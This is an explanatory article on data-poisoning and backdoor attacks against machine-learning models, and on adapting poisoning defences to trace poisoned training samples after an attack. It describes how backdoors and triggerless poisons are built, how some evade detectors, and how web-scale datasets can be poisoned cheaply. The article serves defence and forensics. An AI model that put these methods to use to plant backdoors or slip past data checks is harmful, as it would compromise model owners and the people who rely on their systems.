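# Using data-poisoning defences as forensic tools after an attack

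## Poisoning attacks and the evidence they leave

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts manipulated examples, and the trained model then makes a particular mistake that the attacker wanted, often while behaving normally otherwise. Most research on poisoning concerns prevention. Tools such as spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse, Deep k-NN and norm-based filters search a training set or a finished model for signs of poison before anyone relies on the model. Some attacks still get through, and the model's owner then has to work out which training samples caused the mistake. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) called this task traceback and also tried using the preventive tools for it after an attack. How well they work depends on what the attacker did to the data, since that determines what evidence there is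 to find.

### How poisoned samples change a classifier

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Training means showing it labelled examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. This process does not check whether the labels are correct. The model's owner rarely creates all the examples. Companies scrape them from the web, buy them or accept them from users, and Shan and colleagues note that the data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. An attacker with access at any point along the way can add poisoned samples, which are training examples inserted or altered to make the trained model misbehave.

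The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training data. The trained network classified about 90% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the yellow square that sets it off is the trigger. On ordinary signs, the network's average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the network labelled the photo a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

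Why does the network do so well on ordinary signs? Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts:

total loss = Σ ℓ(clean image, true label) + Σ ℓ(image with trigger, attacker's label)

The two parts hardly conflict. Clean stop signs have no yellow square, so the network can learn to classify them correctly and still classify the poisoned ones as the attacker wants. An owner who tests the model on clean images sees only the effect of the first part.

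Poisoned data is one of several ways to plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists editing the weights of a published model and flipping bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. These attacks may leave no clear signature in the training data, so searching that data is the wrong way to investigate them. Traceback concerns attackers who control some of the data and nothing else.

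### Backdoors with dirty and clean labels

The yellow-square attack is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of samples as well as their content. This is simple and effective, but anyone who looks at a poisoned sample sees a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample keeps a correct-looking label. Sometimes the attacker has to use a clean-label attack because someone else labels the data.

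Shan and colleagues tested traceback on six attacks, and four of them are backdoors. Three of these use dirty labels:

- BadNets is the attack just described. Shan and colleagues ran it with a yellow square on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes).
- The Trojan attack replaces the arbitrary patch with a computed one. The attacker optimises the pixels of the trigger so that it strongly excites chosen neurons inside the network, which makes the backdoor more reliable. In the traceback tests the victim was a face-recognition model and the trigger a patch of 59 by 59 pixels.
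- Physical backdoors use an object that a person can wear, so the attacker has no need to edit an image at the moment of attack. Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with seven such objects, among them sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings, and gave the photos another person's label. Every object except the earrings worked more than 90% of the time, though the attacker had to poison 15–25% of the data. Shan and colleagues reused the photos at a lower rate, 10%, with what they describe as eyeglasses; the original list has only sunglasses, so this is presumably the same object.

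The fourth backdoor attack uses correctly labelled poison. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) attacked models that sort Windows programs into malware and harmless software. Security companies train these models on files that users submit, and antivirus engines supply the labels, so the attacker cannot choose the labels. Instead, the attacker takes harmless programs, sets some of their measurable features to chosen values, and submits the programs, which are still correctly labelled harmless. Later the attacker gives real malware the same feature values, and the model classifies it as harmless. Severi and colleagues chose the features using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's decision. With a trigger of 128 features (out of 2,351) and 1% of the training data poisoned, a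 neural-network detector recognised on average under 1% of the disguised malware that a clean model had caught. Shan and colleagues describe the poison as being in malware files, but in the original attack it is in harmless ones, a difference that matters when deciding which files to search for poison.

### Feature space and the triggerless attacks

The two remaining attacks have no trigger. Understanding them requires some idea of what happens inside a network, and the preventive tools depend on the same idea.

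A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The results are called the layer's activations. At the second-to-last layer, an image is represented by a list of perhaps several hundred activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a feature space. Images that the network responds to in similar ways lie close together in this space, and images of one class tend to form a cloud. The last layer simply draws flat boundaries between the clouds.

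A backdoor can show up in a network's internal activations. When Gu and colleagues compared activations in the last convolutional layer (close to the output) of one of their traffic-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. A stop sign with a yellow square may be labelled "speed limit" and still sit visibly apart from real speed-limit signs in feature space. Each of the four preventive tools relies on some version of the assumption that poisoned samples look unusual in the network's internal representation even where the samples themselves look normal, which holds much better for some attacks than for others.

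A triggerless attack is a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen, unmodified input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner. The attacker wants the scanner to classify one particular bag as safe, and cannot alter the bag's image at the checkpoint but can alter a few training images. A human inspector sees nothing wrong with those images and labels them correctly, and the trained system works until it scans that bag.

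Bullseye Polytope achieves this by geometry. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, wanted a network to label one photo of a frog as a ship. They took five ship photos and changed the pixels slightly, until the five points surrounded the frog's point in feature space and the frog lay at their average:

φ(frog) ≈ [φ(ship 1) + φ(ship 2) + … + φ(ship 5)] / 5

Here φ is the part of the network that turns an image into a point in feature space. Because the last layer's boundaries are flat, if it puts all five ships on the "ship" side, everything between them falls on that side too, including the frog. The attack works best when the victim takes φ from an existing model and trains only the last layer (transfer learning), because the poison then cannot change the feature space in which the attacker placed it. Adding more poison also helps. In one set of tests by Aghakhani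 and colleagues, using ten altered ships instead of five raised the success rate from 42.5% to 57.75%.

Witches' Brew targets networks trained from scratch, whose feature space does not exist until training produces it. The attack uses the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the network's parameters. The attacker cannot insert the target image with the wrong label, so they alter other, correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the direction that the mislabelled target's would. Training on the altered images then makes the network misclassify the target, even though the target is not in the training set. Geiping and colleagues fooled an ImageNet model 80% of the time by altering 0.05% of the training images. Their perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to each value of a sample, was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

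The six attacks leave behind very different amounts of poisoned data. The table gives each attack's injection rate (the share of the training data that is poisoned) in the tests by Shan and colleagues, and the approximate number of poisoned samples this implies.

| Attack | Type | Data | Injection rate | Poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | dirty-label backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5,000 |
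| BadNets | dirty-label backdoor | ImageNet | 10% | 128,000 |
| Trojan | dirty-label backdoor | VGGFace (faces) | 10% | 262,000 |
| Physical backdoor | dirty-label backdoor | photos of volunteers | 10% | 76 |
| Malware backdoor | clean-label backdoor | EMBER (Windows programs) | 1% | 6,000 |
| Witches' Brew | triggerless | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 500 |
| Witches' Brew | triggerless | ImageNet | 1% | 12,800 |
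| Bullseye Polytope | triggerless | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 5 |
| Bullseye Polytope | triggerless | ImageNet | 0.01% | 128 |

### What an investigator has to work with

A defence has to act before anyone has seen an attack. Any backdoor is still dormant, nobody knows the trigger or the target, and there may be no attack at all, so the defender can only look for anomalies and guess which are malicious. A forensic tool is used after an attack, when more information is available. In *Poison Forensics*, a set of lecture slides on the traceback paper, Rose says that prevention is preferable because it avoids the damage, but that attackers' strategies are hard to anticipate, and that after an attack the investigator has new knowledge about the attacker.

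The new evidence is the misclassification event, which consists of the input that revealed the attack and the wrong label the model gave it. In a backdoor attack, this is a strong clue because the input contains the trigger and the poisoned samples contain some version of it. It is a weaker clue in a triggerless attack, where the input might be an ordinary photo of a frog and the poisoned samples ordinary-looking photos of ships.

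Shan and colleagues assume that the model's owner, or a third party the owner trusts, runs the investigation. The investigator therefore has the model's parameters and architecture, the training procedure and the complete training set. Some defences are designed for situations with less access. Neural Cleanse, for example, is designed to work without the full training data. An investigation can also take hours or days, whereas a tool that screens live inputs must produce a result immediately.

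The investigator does not know the type of attack, how many samples the attacker poisoned, or whether other attackers have poisoned the same model. The investigator may not even know whether poisoning is to blame. Models also make errors without being attacked, and in an evasion attack the attacker manipulates the input without changing the training data.

### Precision, recall and the goals of traceback

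Precision and recall measure how well a tool identifies poisoned samples. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned samples that the tool flags. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned, and a tool flags 120 images, of which 90 are poisoned. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. A tool can easily score well on either measure while doing badly on the other. For example, a tool that flags the entire training set has a recall of 100% but a precision of 1%.

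Precision also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, a tool that finds every poisoned sample and wrongly flags one clean sample in a thousand would flag 5,000 poisoned images and 45 clean ones, a precision of 99%. Against Bullseye Polytope on the same data, it would flag 5 poisoned images and about 50 clean ones, so precision would drop to 9% even though the false-positive rate is the same.

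An investigator wants high precision above all, because a wrong flag can lead to a false accusation against whoever supplied the sample. Shan and colleagues say the tool should return only the samples behind the observed attack, so flagging poison that a second attacker planted for some other purpose counts as an error. High recall also matters, because several parties may have contributed poison to the same attack, and a tool that finds only half of it may miss some of those parties.

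Their last requirement is that the tool should work without prior knowledge of the attack type. Adapted defences are at a disadvantage here because their designers had particular attacks in mind. Shan and colleagues tested spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse only against the backdoors, and Deep k-NN and the norm-based filter only against the triggerless attacks. An investigator with one misclassified photo would have to guess which pair to use, or run all four and decide which result to believe.

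## The arguments for and against reusing a defence after an attack

An existing detector is an obvious tool to try after an attack because its code is available, it runs on data the investigator already has, and it is designed to find poisoned samples. However, the attack may have succeeded because this detector, or a similar one, had already screened the data and missed the poison.

### The case for reuse

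Defenders and investigators can use the same detector because both need a list of suspect samples in the training set. A defender deletes those samples and retrains the model, while an investigator looks up who supplied them.

That argument covers only defences that produce a list. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and recorded what each defence does. Some find poisoned samples, some decide whether a model contains a backdoor, and some remove the backdoor. Pruning neurons is one way to remove it. *UTrace* (2024), a paper on tracing poison in jointly trained models, contrasts this with identifying the malicious samples directly. Pruning can repair a model without showing its owner who sent the poison. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) similarly criticises defences for language models that look up documents before answering, because these defences reduce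 the immediate harm but often don't show the owner what to delete afterwards.

For the defences that do produce a list, it matters surprisingly little whether they run before or after the attack. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, observed that most detectors of poisoned samples follow what they call a post-hoc workflow:

1. Train a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns any backdoor the data contains.
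2. Use this model to turn every training sample into a set of measurements, such as its coordinates in feature space.
3. Choose a rule that separates poisoned from clean samples, catching as much poison as possible without flagging too many clean samples.
4. Apply the rule to every sample and flag the ones that look poisoned.

Spectral signatures works this way, and *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes the filtering of collected data similarly. A supposedly preventive tool therefore already examines a model that has learned the backdoor. None of the four steps depends on whether the attacker has used the trigger yet, so an investigator can carry them out as well as the defender could. Abad and colleagues count nearly 60% of backdoor defences as working on a finished model. They describe this as a reactive stage, where the defender assumes that the attack has already succeeded, meaning only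 that the backdoor is in the model, whether or not anyone has seen it work.

The order of moves also favours the investigator. In a study of language-model poisoning with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Qi and colleagues call this the defender's "home field" advantage, because once the attacker has handed over the data, the defender can process it and train on it in any way they like. An investigator has the same advantages and more time, and can even use a detector that did not exist when the attacker prepared the poison.

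Finally, unlike a defender, an investigator knows that there was an attack. Detectors flag some samples even when the data is clean. In tests by Qi and colleagues, spectral signatures flagged 15% of a CIFAR-10 training set that contained no poison. A defender therefore cannot easily tell from such a list whether there is any poison to find. An investigator can, but only after ruling out an ordinary error or an evasion attack, and the adapted tools do not help with ruling these out.

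The investigator also knows which label the attack produced. In all six attacks described earlier, the poisoned samples carry the label that the model later gives by mistake. If the model labelled a frog "ship", the investigator needs to search only the training images labelled "ship". Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and 500 of the 5,000 images labelled "ship" are poisoned. A detector finds all 500 but also flags 1% of clean images. Run on the whole set, it flags 495 clean images, and its precision is 50%. Run on the images labelled "ship" alone, it flags 45 clean images, and its precision is 92%. The gain is much smaller for a malware detector, which has only two classes. It disappears if the tool already identifies the target class. Qi and colleagues note that many of the best detectors try to do this.

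### The paradox and the selection effect behind it

Shan and colleagues call adapting defences for forensics "slightly paradoxical", since "waterproof defenses would obviate the very need for forensics". Taken literally, this is a weak objection, because no defence is waterproof, and they tested four adapted defences anyway. A related but more serious problem is that when a defence has screened the data, investigators see only the attacks it missed, which are not a fair sample of all attacks.

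A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 attackers each poison one model, 80 with simple attacks and 20 with strong ones. Every model's owner runs the same defence, which catches 95% of the simple attacks and 5% of the strong ones.

| Attack | Number | Caught by the defence | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Strong | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| All | 100 | 77 | 23 |

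Strong attacks were 20 of the 100 attacks but 19 of the 23 that got through (83%). If the owners of those 23 models rerun the same tool on the same data at the same threshold, it finds none of them. If nobody had run a defence beforehand, all 100 attacks would have reached an investigator and the tool would have caught 77. Its forensic success rate is therefore zero in the first case and 77% in the second, even though the tool is equally good in both.

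The zero and the 83% have different causes. The zero comes from repeating a test whose result is already known, and would still be zero if all the attacks were equally hard to detect. The other figure is 83% because the tool is better at catching simple attacks than strong ones. This second effect matters to an investigator who switches to another tool, because the new tool will be used on a harder mix of attacks than its designers probably tested it on.

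Detection can be partial, unlike in the example. A defence might remove 60% of the poisoned samples and still leave enough for the attack to work. The investigator should then look at the deleted samples, since they may point to the same supplier. A second run may also differ from the first if it uses a newly trained model. Qi and colleagues repeated each of their experiments three times, and some tools gave very unstable results. Activation clustering, which splits each class into groups according to the network's activations, found on average 65.6% of the poison in one attack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 46.4 points. Two runs near 98% and one at zero would give those figures. If the variation comes from training rather than from the choice of images to poison, running the defence again with a newly trained model has some value.

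Attackers can make the selection worse by learning which defences their victims use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a 2022 survey of poisoning research, describes adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to get around particular defences. Suppose half of the 100 attacks in the example are now strong. The defence catches 50 of the 100, and 95% of those it misses are strong. Even if nobody had screened the data, the same tool would now catch only half of the attacks, so skipping the first screening does not fully answer the objection.

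A second selection effect helps the investigator, because an attack too weak to change the model's behaviour never leads to an investigation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that filtering training data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it, and describes a trade-off between how well an attack succeeds and how well it avoids detection. Investigators should therefore see fewer of the faintest attempts than defenders do. This may not help much, because some attacks, such as Bullseye Polytope, need only a handful of altered images.

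### Exceptions to the objection

The objection to reusing a defence is strongest when the owner has already run the same tool, at the same threshold, on the same data. It weakens if any of these is different, though not always by much.

Many owners may have run no defence before the attack. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey of industry, 22 of 25 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The figure is old and concerns security in general rather than poisoning alone, but it suggests that many attacks would have met no detector. An attacker who expects no detector also has little reason to use a strong attack. The experiments by Shan and colleagues resemble this situation, because they planted the poison themselves and ran each adapted tool without first discarding the attacks it would have caught. Their good results for adapted tools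 against simple backdoors therefore apply to an owner who had not screened the data, and are not evidence that running a defence a second time would work.

**Poison can arrive after the data has been screened.** Shan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who breaks into a server after a defence has checked the data but before training begins. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that no break-in is necessary. Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the dataset's curators check it. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can decide what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. They also described an attack on datasets built from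 snapshots of Wikipedia, in which the attacker edits a page just before the snapshot is taken. The snapshot keeps the edit even if moderators soon undo it.

If the owner relied on the curators' checks, no tool has examined the poisoned version, so running one now is a first attempt rather than a repeat. The investigator needs the exact copy that the model trained on, because a fresh download might be different again. The exception covers fewer cases when owners screen their own downloads, or when datasets publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that users can check whether it has changed. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted such checks after hearing of the problem.

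**The threshold was lenient.** Qi and colleagues write the detector's task as an optimisation problem:

maximise recall, subject to: false-positive rate ≤ ε

Here ε is the share of clean samples that the defender is willing to lose. Defenders keep it small because discarding good data can make the model worse. An investigator can use a larger ε because flagging a sample doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, suppose that at ε = 0.5% the detector finds 100 of the poisoned images and flags about 250 clean ones. The attack still works because so little poison is removed. At ε = 10% the detector finds 450 poisoned images but also flags 4,950 clean ones, so precision drops from 29% to 8%. The 5,400 flagged images are useful if the investigator has some other way of checking them, but the flags alone are very weak grounds for accusing anyone.

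An investigator can use a different detector from the one that missed the attack, which may help because two detectors can fail on different attacks. Qi and colleagues tested two detectors on TaCT, a backdoor attack designed to hide in feature space, with a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. One was spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in feature space, and the other was SPECTRE, a later detector that does the same with more robust statistics. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found 25% of the poison and SPECTRE found all of it. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photos, spectral signatures found 99% and SPECTRE found none. An owner whose SPECTRE scan had missed the attack on traffic signs would have had good reason to try the older tool, although it also flagged a quarter of the clean images.

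Confusion training, a newer method proposed by Qi and colleagues, may do better still. It departs from the post-hoc workflow by retraining the model with a small set of clean images mixed into the training data. It gives these images deliberately wrong labels, which change at every step, and a large weight. This stops the model from learning what ordinary images look like, but the model can still learn the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The training samples whose labels it still predicts correctly are therefore the suspects. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the method found at least 94% of the poison in every attack they tried, including TaCT, and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. An investigator could use it after an attack.

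Switching tools helps less when the tools share an assumption. The physical backdoor of Wenger and colleagues got past four defences, including spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. When Shan and colleagues ran these two defences after the attack, Neural Cleanse found none of the poison. Spectral signatures found about two-thirds of it, but more than half of the samples it flagged were clean, so an investigator would have gained some leads but no safe basis for an accusation. Shared weaknesses may well be common, because researchers tend to develop defences against the same few attacks. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of papers test their defence only against dirty-label attacks, and that very few test it against an attacker who knows about the defence.

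**The attack supplied new information.** This may be the most important exception. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. An attacker can design a trigger that looks like a rare but plausible detail of a photo, and a detector has no reason to suspect it more than any other rare detail. A misclassified input gives the investigator a reason to suspect particular details, because they can look for training images that share an unusual detail with it and carry the label the model wrongly gave it.

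According to the same paper, a tennis ball in an image already works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet, even though nobody altered the data. Investigators should be careful, because a list of the "responsible" images would in that case lead to innocent suppliers.

An adapted defence can easily use one part of the new information, the label, because most detectors can run on a single class. The input itself is harder to use, and the four adaptations that Shan and colleagues describe do not use it. A detector redesigned around the input would be closer to the purpose-built methods that compete with adapted defences. One such method, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, starts from a malicious code suggestion that a user has reported. More information also does not guarantee success. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*,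 gave filters for language-model training data a full description of an attack, including its target. The filters still caught under 6% of the poison, although filters of the same kind caught all of it in several simpler attacks.

### What the disagreement turns on

Neither side thinks that adapted defences always work or that they never do. NIST describes poison forensics as a complement to existing defences that are "not always resilient", which is compatible with either position. The disagreement is about how often the exceptions apply and how much they help, and it comes down to a few questions that experiments can answer:

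- **Do different tools miss the same attacks?** If their failures are largely independent, trying a second and third tool is a good bet. If the strong attacks defeat all of them, running four tools mostly produces four lists of innocent samples.
- **When a tool misses an attack, is there anything for it to find?** The poisoned samples may stand out slightly, but not enough to cross the threshold. A looser threshold or the correct target class can then rescue the tool. If the attack leaves the poisoned samples mixed in with the clean ones in feature space, neither will help.
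- **How much of the advantage of purpose-built tools comes from the extra information they receive?** The traceback system of Shan and colleagues uses both the misclassified input and its label. In their comparison it competed with adapted tools that did not use the input, so the results cannot separate the value of the method from the value of the evidence. A fairer test would at least restrict every adapted tool to the class that the attack produced.
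- **What will the investigator do with the list?** Deleting a few hundred clean images along with the poison does little harm to a large dataset. Accusing the people who supplied those images is another matter, and a detector that is accurate enough for the first purpose may be far too inaccurate for the second.

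## The case for tools that start from the observed attack

An adapted defence flags unusual samples without using the misclassified input, so it may flag mislabelled photos, rare but genuine ones, or poison from an unrelated attack. An investigator can instead test causes directly by removing some samples from the training data and checking whether the model still makes the mistake.

Poisoned examples work as a group, so testing them one at a time reveals little. Removing one of 5,000 yellow-square images changes almost nothing, because the other 4,999 are enough to create the backdoor. A thorough search would have to train a new model for every subset of the training data, which is infeasible even for a small dataset. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, some of which work much better than others.

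### Scoring samples one at a time

Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how the loss on one input would change if a single sample had been missing from the training data. No retraining is necessary:

influence(z, event) ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(event)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is a training sample, n is the number of samples, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. The score is high when training on z moves the parameters in a direction that makes the observed mistake more likely.

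Shan and colleagues tried this on BadNets with CIFAR-10, and precision and recall were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Both of the adapted backdoor defences did far better on the same CIFAR-10 attack without using the misclassified input. Knowing which input was misclassified therefore helps little unless the method uses that information well.

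The poor result has two explanations, and each has led to a different tool. Shan and colleagues blame the group effect, in which each poisoned sample contributes so little that its share is hard to measure. Their tool therefore does not score samples individually.

### Removing groups and replaying the event

Their tool asks only a yes-or-no question about a group of samples. Let x be the misclassified input, y the wrong label, F the original model and F⁻ a model trained without the group. The group counts as innocent if

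ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y)

A low loss here means the model is confident in the wrong label, so the condition holds when the model is at least as confident in that label without the group as with it.

Removing clean data can make a model more confident in its mistake. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and the investigator removes 25,000 clean ones. The poison now makes up 20% of the data instead of 10%, and fewer clean images compete with it. Shan and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss on attack inputs doesn't rise after the removal, the remaining data contains at least as large a share of poison as before. One form of the proof assumes a model that learns perfectly from unlimited data, and the other assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The theorem therefore makes the test plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

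The full procedure has five steps:

1. Map every training sample to a point by computing ∇_θ ℓ(F(sample), NULL). Here θ stands for the parameters of the last layer, and NULL is a "no knowledge" label that gives every class the same probability. The result describes how the last layer would have to change for the model to forget the sample.
2. Split the points into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
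3. Unlearn one cluster, D₁, by fine-tuning a copy of the model to minimise Σ ℓ(F(sample), NULL) over D₁ plus Σ ℓ(F(sample), label) over the rest of the training data. The copy forgets D₁ and keeps what it learned from everything else.
4. Give the copy the misclassified input. If the loss on the wrong label has not risen, discard D₁ as innocent. Otherwise, test the other cluster.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the samples that are left, until no cluster can be split off and discarded. The remaining samples are the suspects.

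When the tool discards a cluster, it stops treating the cluster's samples as possible poison but still counts them as part of "the rest" when it unlearns later clusters.

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label, so the measured losses are easy to convert to probabilities. The table shows these probabilities for two attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Model | BadNets: loss | Probability of wrong label | Bullseye Polytope: loss | Probability of wrong label |
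|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 91% | 0.61 | 54% |
| Without an innocent cluster | 0.02 | 98% | 0.39 | 68% |
| Without a poisoned cluster | 6.91 | 0.1% | 8.81 | 0.01% |

In the BadNets case, unlearning an innocent cluster slightly lowers the model's loss on the image, measured against the attacker's class, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raises it to 6.91 and stops the attack. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of 2.3, so at 6.91 the model clearly favours some other label, presumably the right one. The losses for innocent and poisoned clusters are so far apart that the exact threshold between them hardly matters.

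The test depends on a good split, however. If both clusters contain poison, removing either may raise the loss, and the tool then has nothing to discard. That puts a lot of weight on the map in step 1. For an ordinary last layer with K classes, the gradient for the weights of class k works out as

(p_k − 1/K) · φ(sample)

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k and φ(sample) is the sample's position in feature space. The label that came with the sample plays no part. Two samples that the model confidently puts in the same class differ only in φ, so within the attacker's target class this map is close to the feature space in which several of the adapted defences also work.

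Surprisingly, TaCT, a backdoor attack designed to hide in feature space, reduced the tool's precision and recall by less than 4%. Shan and colleagues say that the poison was inseparable from clean data in the network's activations but still separable in the gradients, which they think better characterise a sample's effect on the model. They leave a comparison of different maps to future work. Running steps 2 to 5 on plain feature-space coordinates would show how much of the tool's performance comes from the gradients and how much from replaying the event.

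### How the tool performed

The evaluation covered the nine attack-dataset combinations listed earlier, at the injection rates given there. For each dirty-label combination, Shan and colleagues picked ten target labels at random and built one version of the attack for each label. They collected 100 successful attack inputs per version, which gave 1,000 misclassification events to trace. The clean-label tests followed the same plan, except that the malware attack had only one target label, "harmless". The adapted defences were later tested against the same attacks.

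In a backdoor attack, the 100 events from one version all lead back to the same poisoned samples, so the thousand events for each combination are evidence from only ten separate attacks.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Minutes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
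| Physical backdoor | photos of volunteers | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |

The results are very good across attacks that have little in common. In the same test, the adapted defences did well only against BadNets and Trojan. The times are for one single-GPU machine, and spreading the Trojan case over five machines cut its time to about 50 minutes.

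Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 is the most impressive row, because only about five of the 50,000 images are poisoned. If the tool was never off by more than one image, its 96.8% recall means it missed a poisoned image in about one in six investigations, and its 98.4% precision means it flagged a clean image in about one in ten. The poisoned images in this attack lie between clusters of clean images, and the tool needed 10.7 rounds of splitting on average, compared with 3.2 for BadNets.

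The poison that the tool misses seems to have had little effect. In the physical backdoor attack, the tool missed about two of the 76 poisoned photos. When Shan and colleagues removed the missed photos and reran the attack, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photos at random. Similarly, when they let the Bullseye Polytope attacker alter images more strongly, the attack succeeded more often and the tool's recall rose from 94.9% to 99.4%. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to repair the model, but less so for an investigator looking for everyone involved, because a supplier whose poison was ineffective could escape notice.

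Shan and colleagues also tested their tool against an attacker who had full knowledge of it, the training data and the model's architecture. The attacker could move the poison closer to clean data in the gradient map, fill the gap between them with harmless samples, split the poison into two groups, or put two triggers into one input. Precision and recall mostly stayed above 94%, and the measures that hid the poison best also greatly weakened the attack. In one series on the Trojan attack, moving the poison closer to clean data cut the attack success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while precision was still 95.9%. This trade-off makes sense because a poisoned sample has to affect the parameters differently from a clean one to teach the model the backdoor. However, the tests covered only countermeasures that the tool's designers thought of themselves.

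Starting from the event also lets this procedure check, in its first round, whether poisoning caused the mistake at all, which the adapted defences cannot do. In an evasion attack or an ordinary error, the mistake depends on fine details of the model that unlearning either cluster should disturb. If the tool cannot discard either cluster in the first round, it reports that poisoning was not the cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 evasion attacks of four types and on ordinary errors, and the tool never wrongly reported poisoning.

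### Comparing the directions of gradients

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the second explanation for why influence functions fail. A sample's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident about the sample's label. If the model gives the label a probability of 90%, the gradient is proportional to 0.1; at 99.99%, it is proportional to 0.0001. Influence functions multiply by this gradient, so they assign little influence to samples the model has learned thoroughly. These often include poisoned samples, because a trigger is easy to learn.

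Influence functions can miss even an obvious cause of a model's behaviour. In a toy experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell 5,000 pictures of frogs from 5,000 of aeroplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to the training data. The networks then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, obviously because of those 150 examples, but influence functions ranked pictures of frogs as the most influential.

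The remedy is to ignore the length of each gradient and compare only directions. Their method, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), does this at several points during training:

GAS(z, event) = Σ_t (η_t / b) · cos(∇ℓ(z; θ_t), ∇ℓ(event; θ_t))

The sum runs over saved copies of the model, where θ_t is the parameters of one copy, η_t is the learning rate at that point and b is the batch size. The cosine is 1 if the training sample and the event push the parameters in the same direction, and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Looking back over training helps because the model had not yet learned the poison in the early copies, so the poison's effect was still visible. The investigator needs those copies and has to repeat the training if nobody kept them.

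Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on four attacks, none of which is among the six that Shan and colleagues used:

- a speech backdoor, in which a burst of white noise makes a model mishear a spoken digit (about 1% of the data poisoned)
- an image backdoor on CIFAR-10, with triggers as small as one pixel (1.5%)
- a triggerless attack on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative (0.07%)
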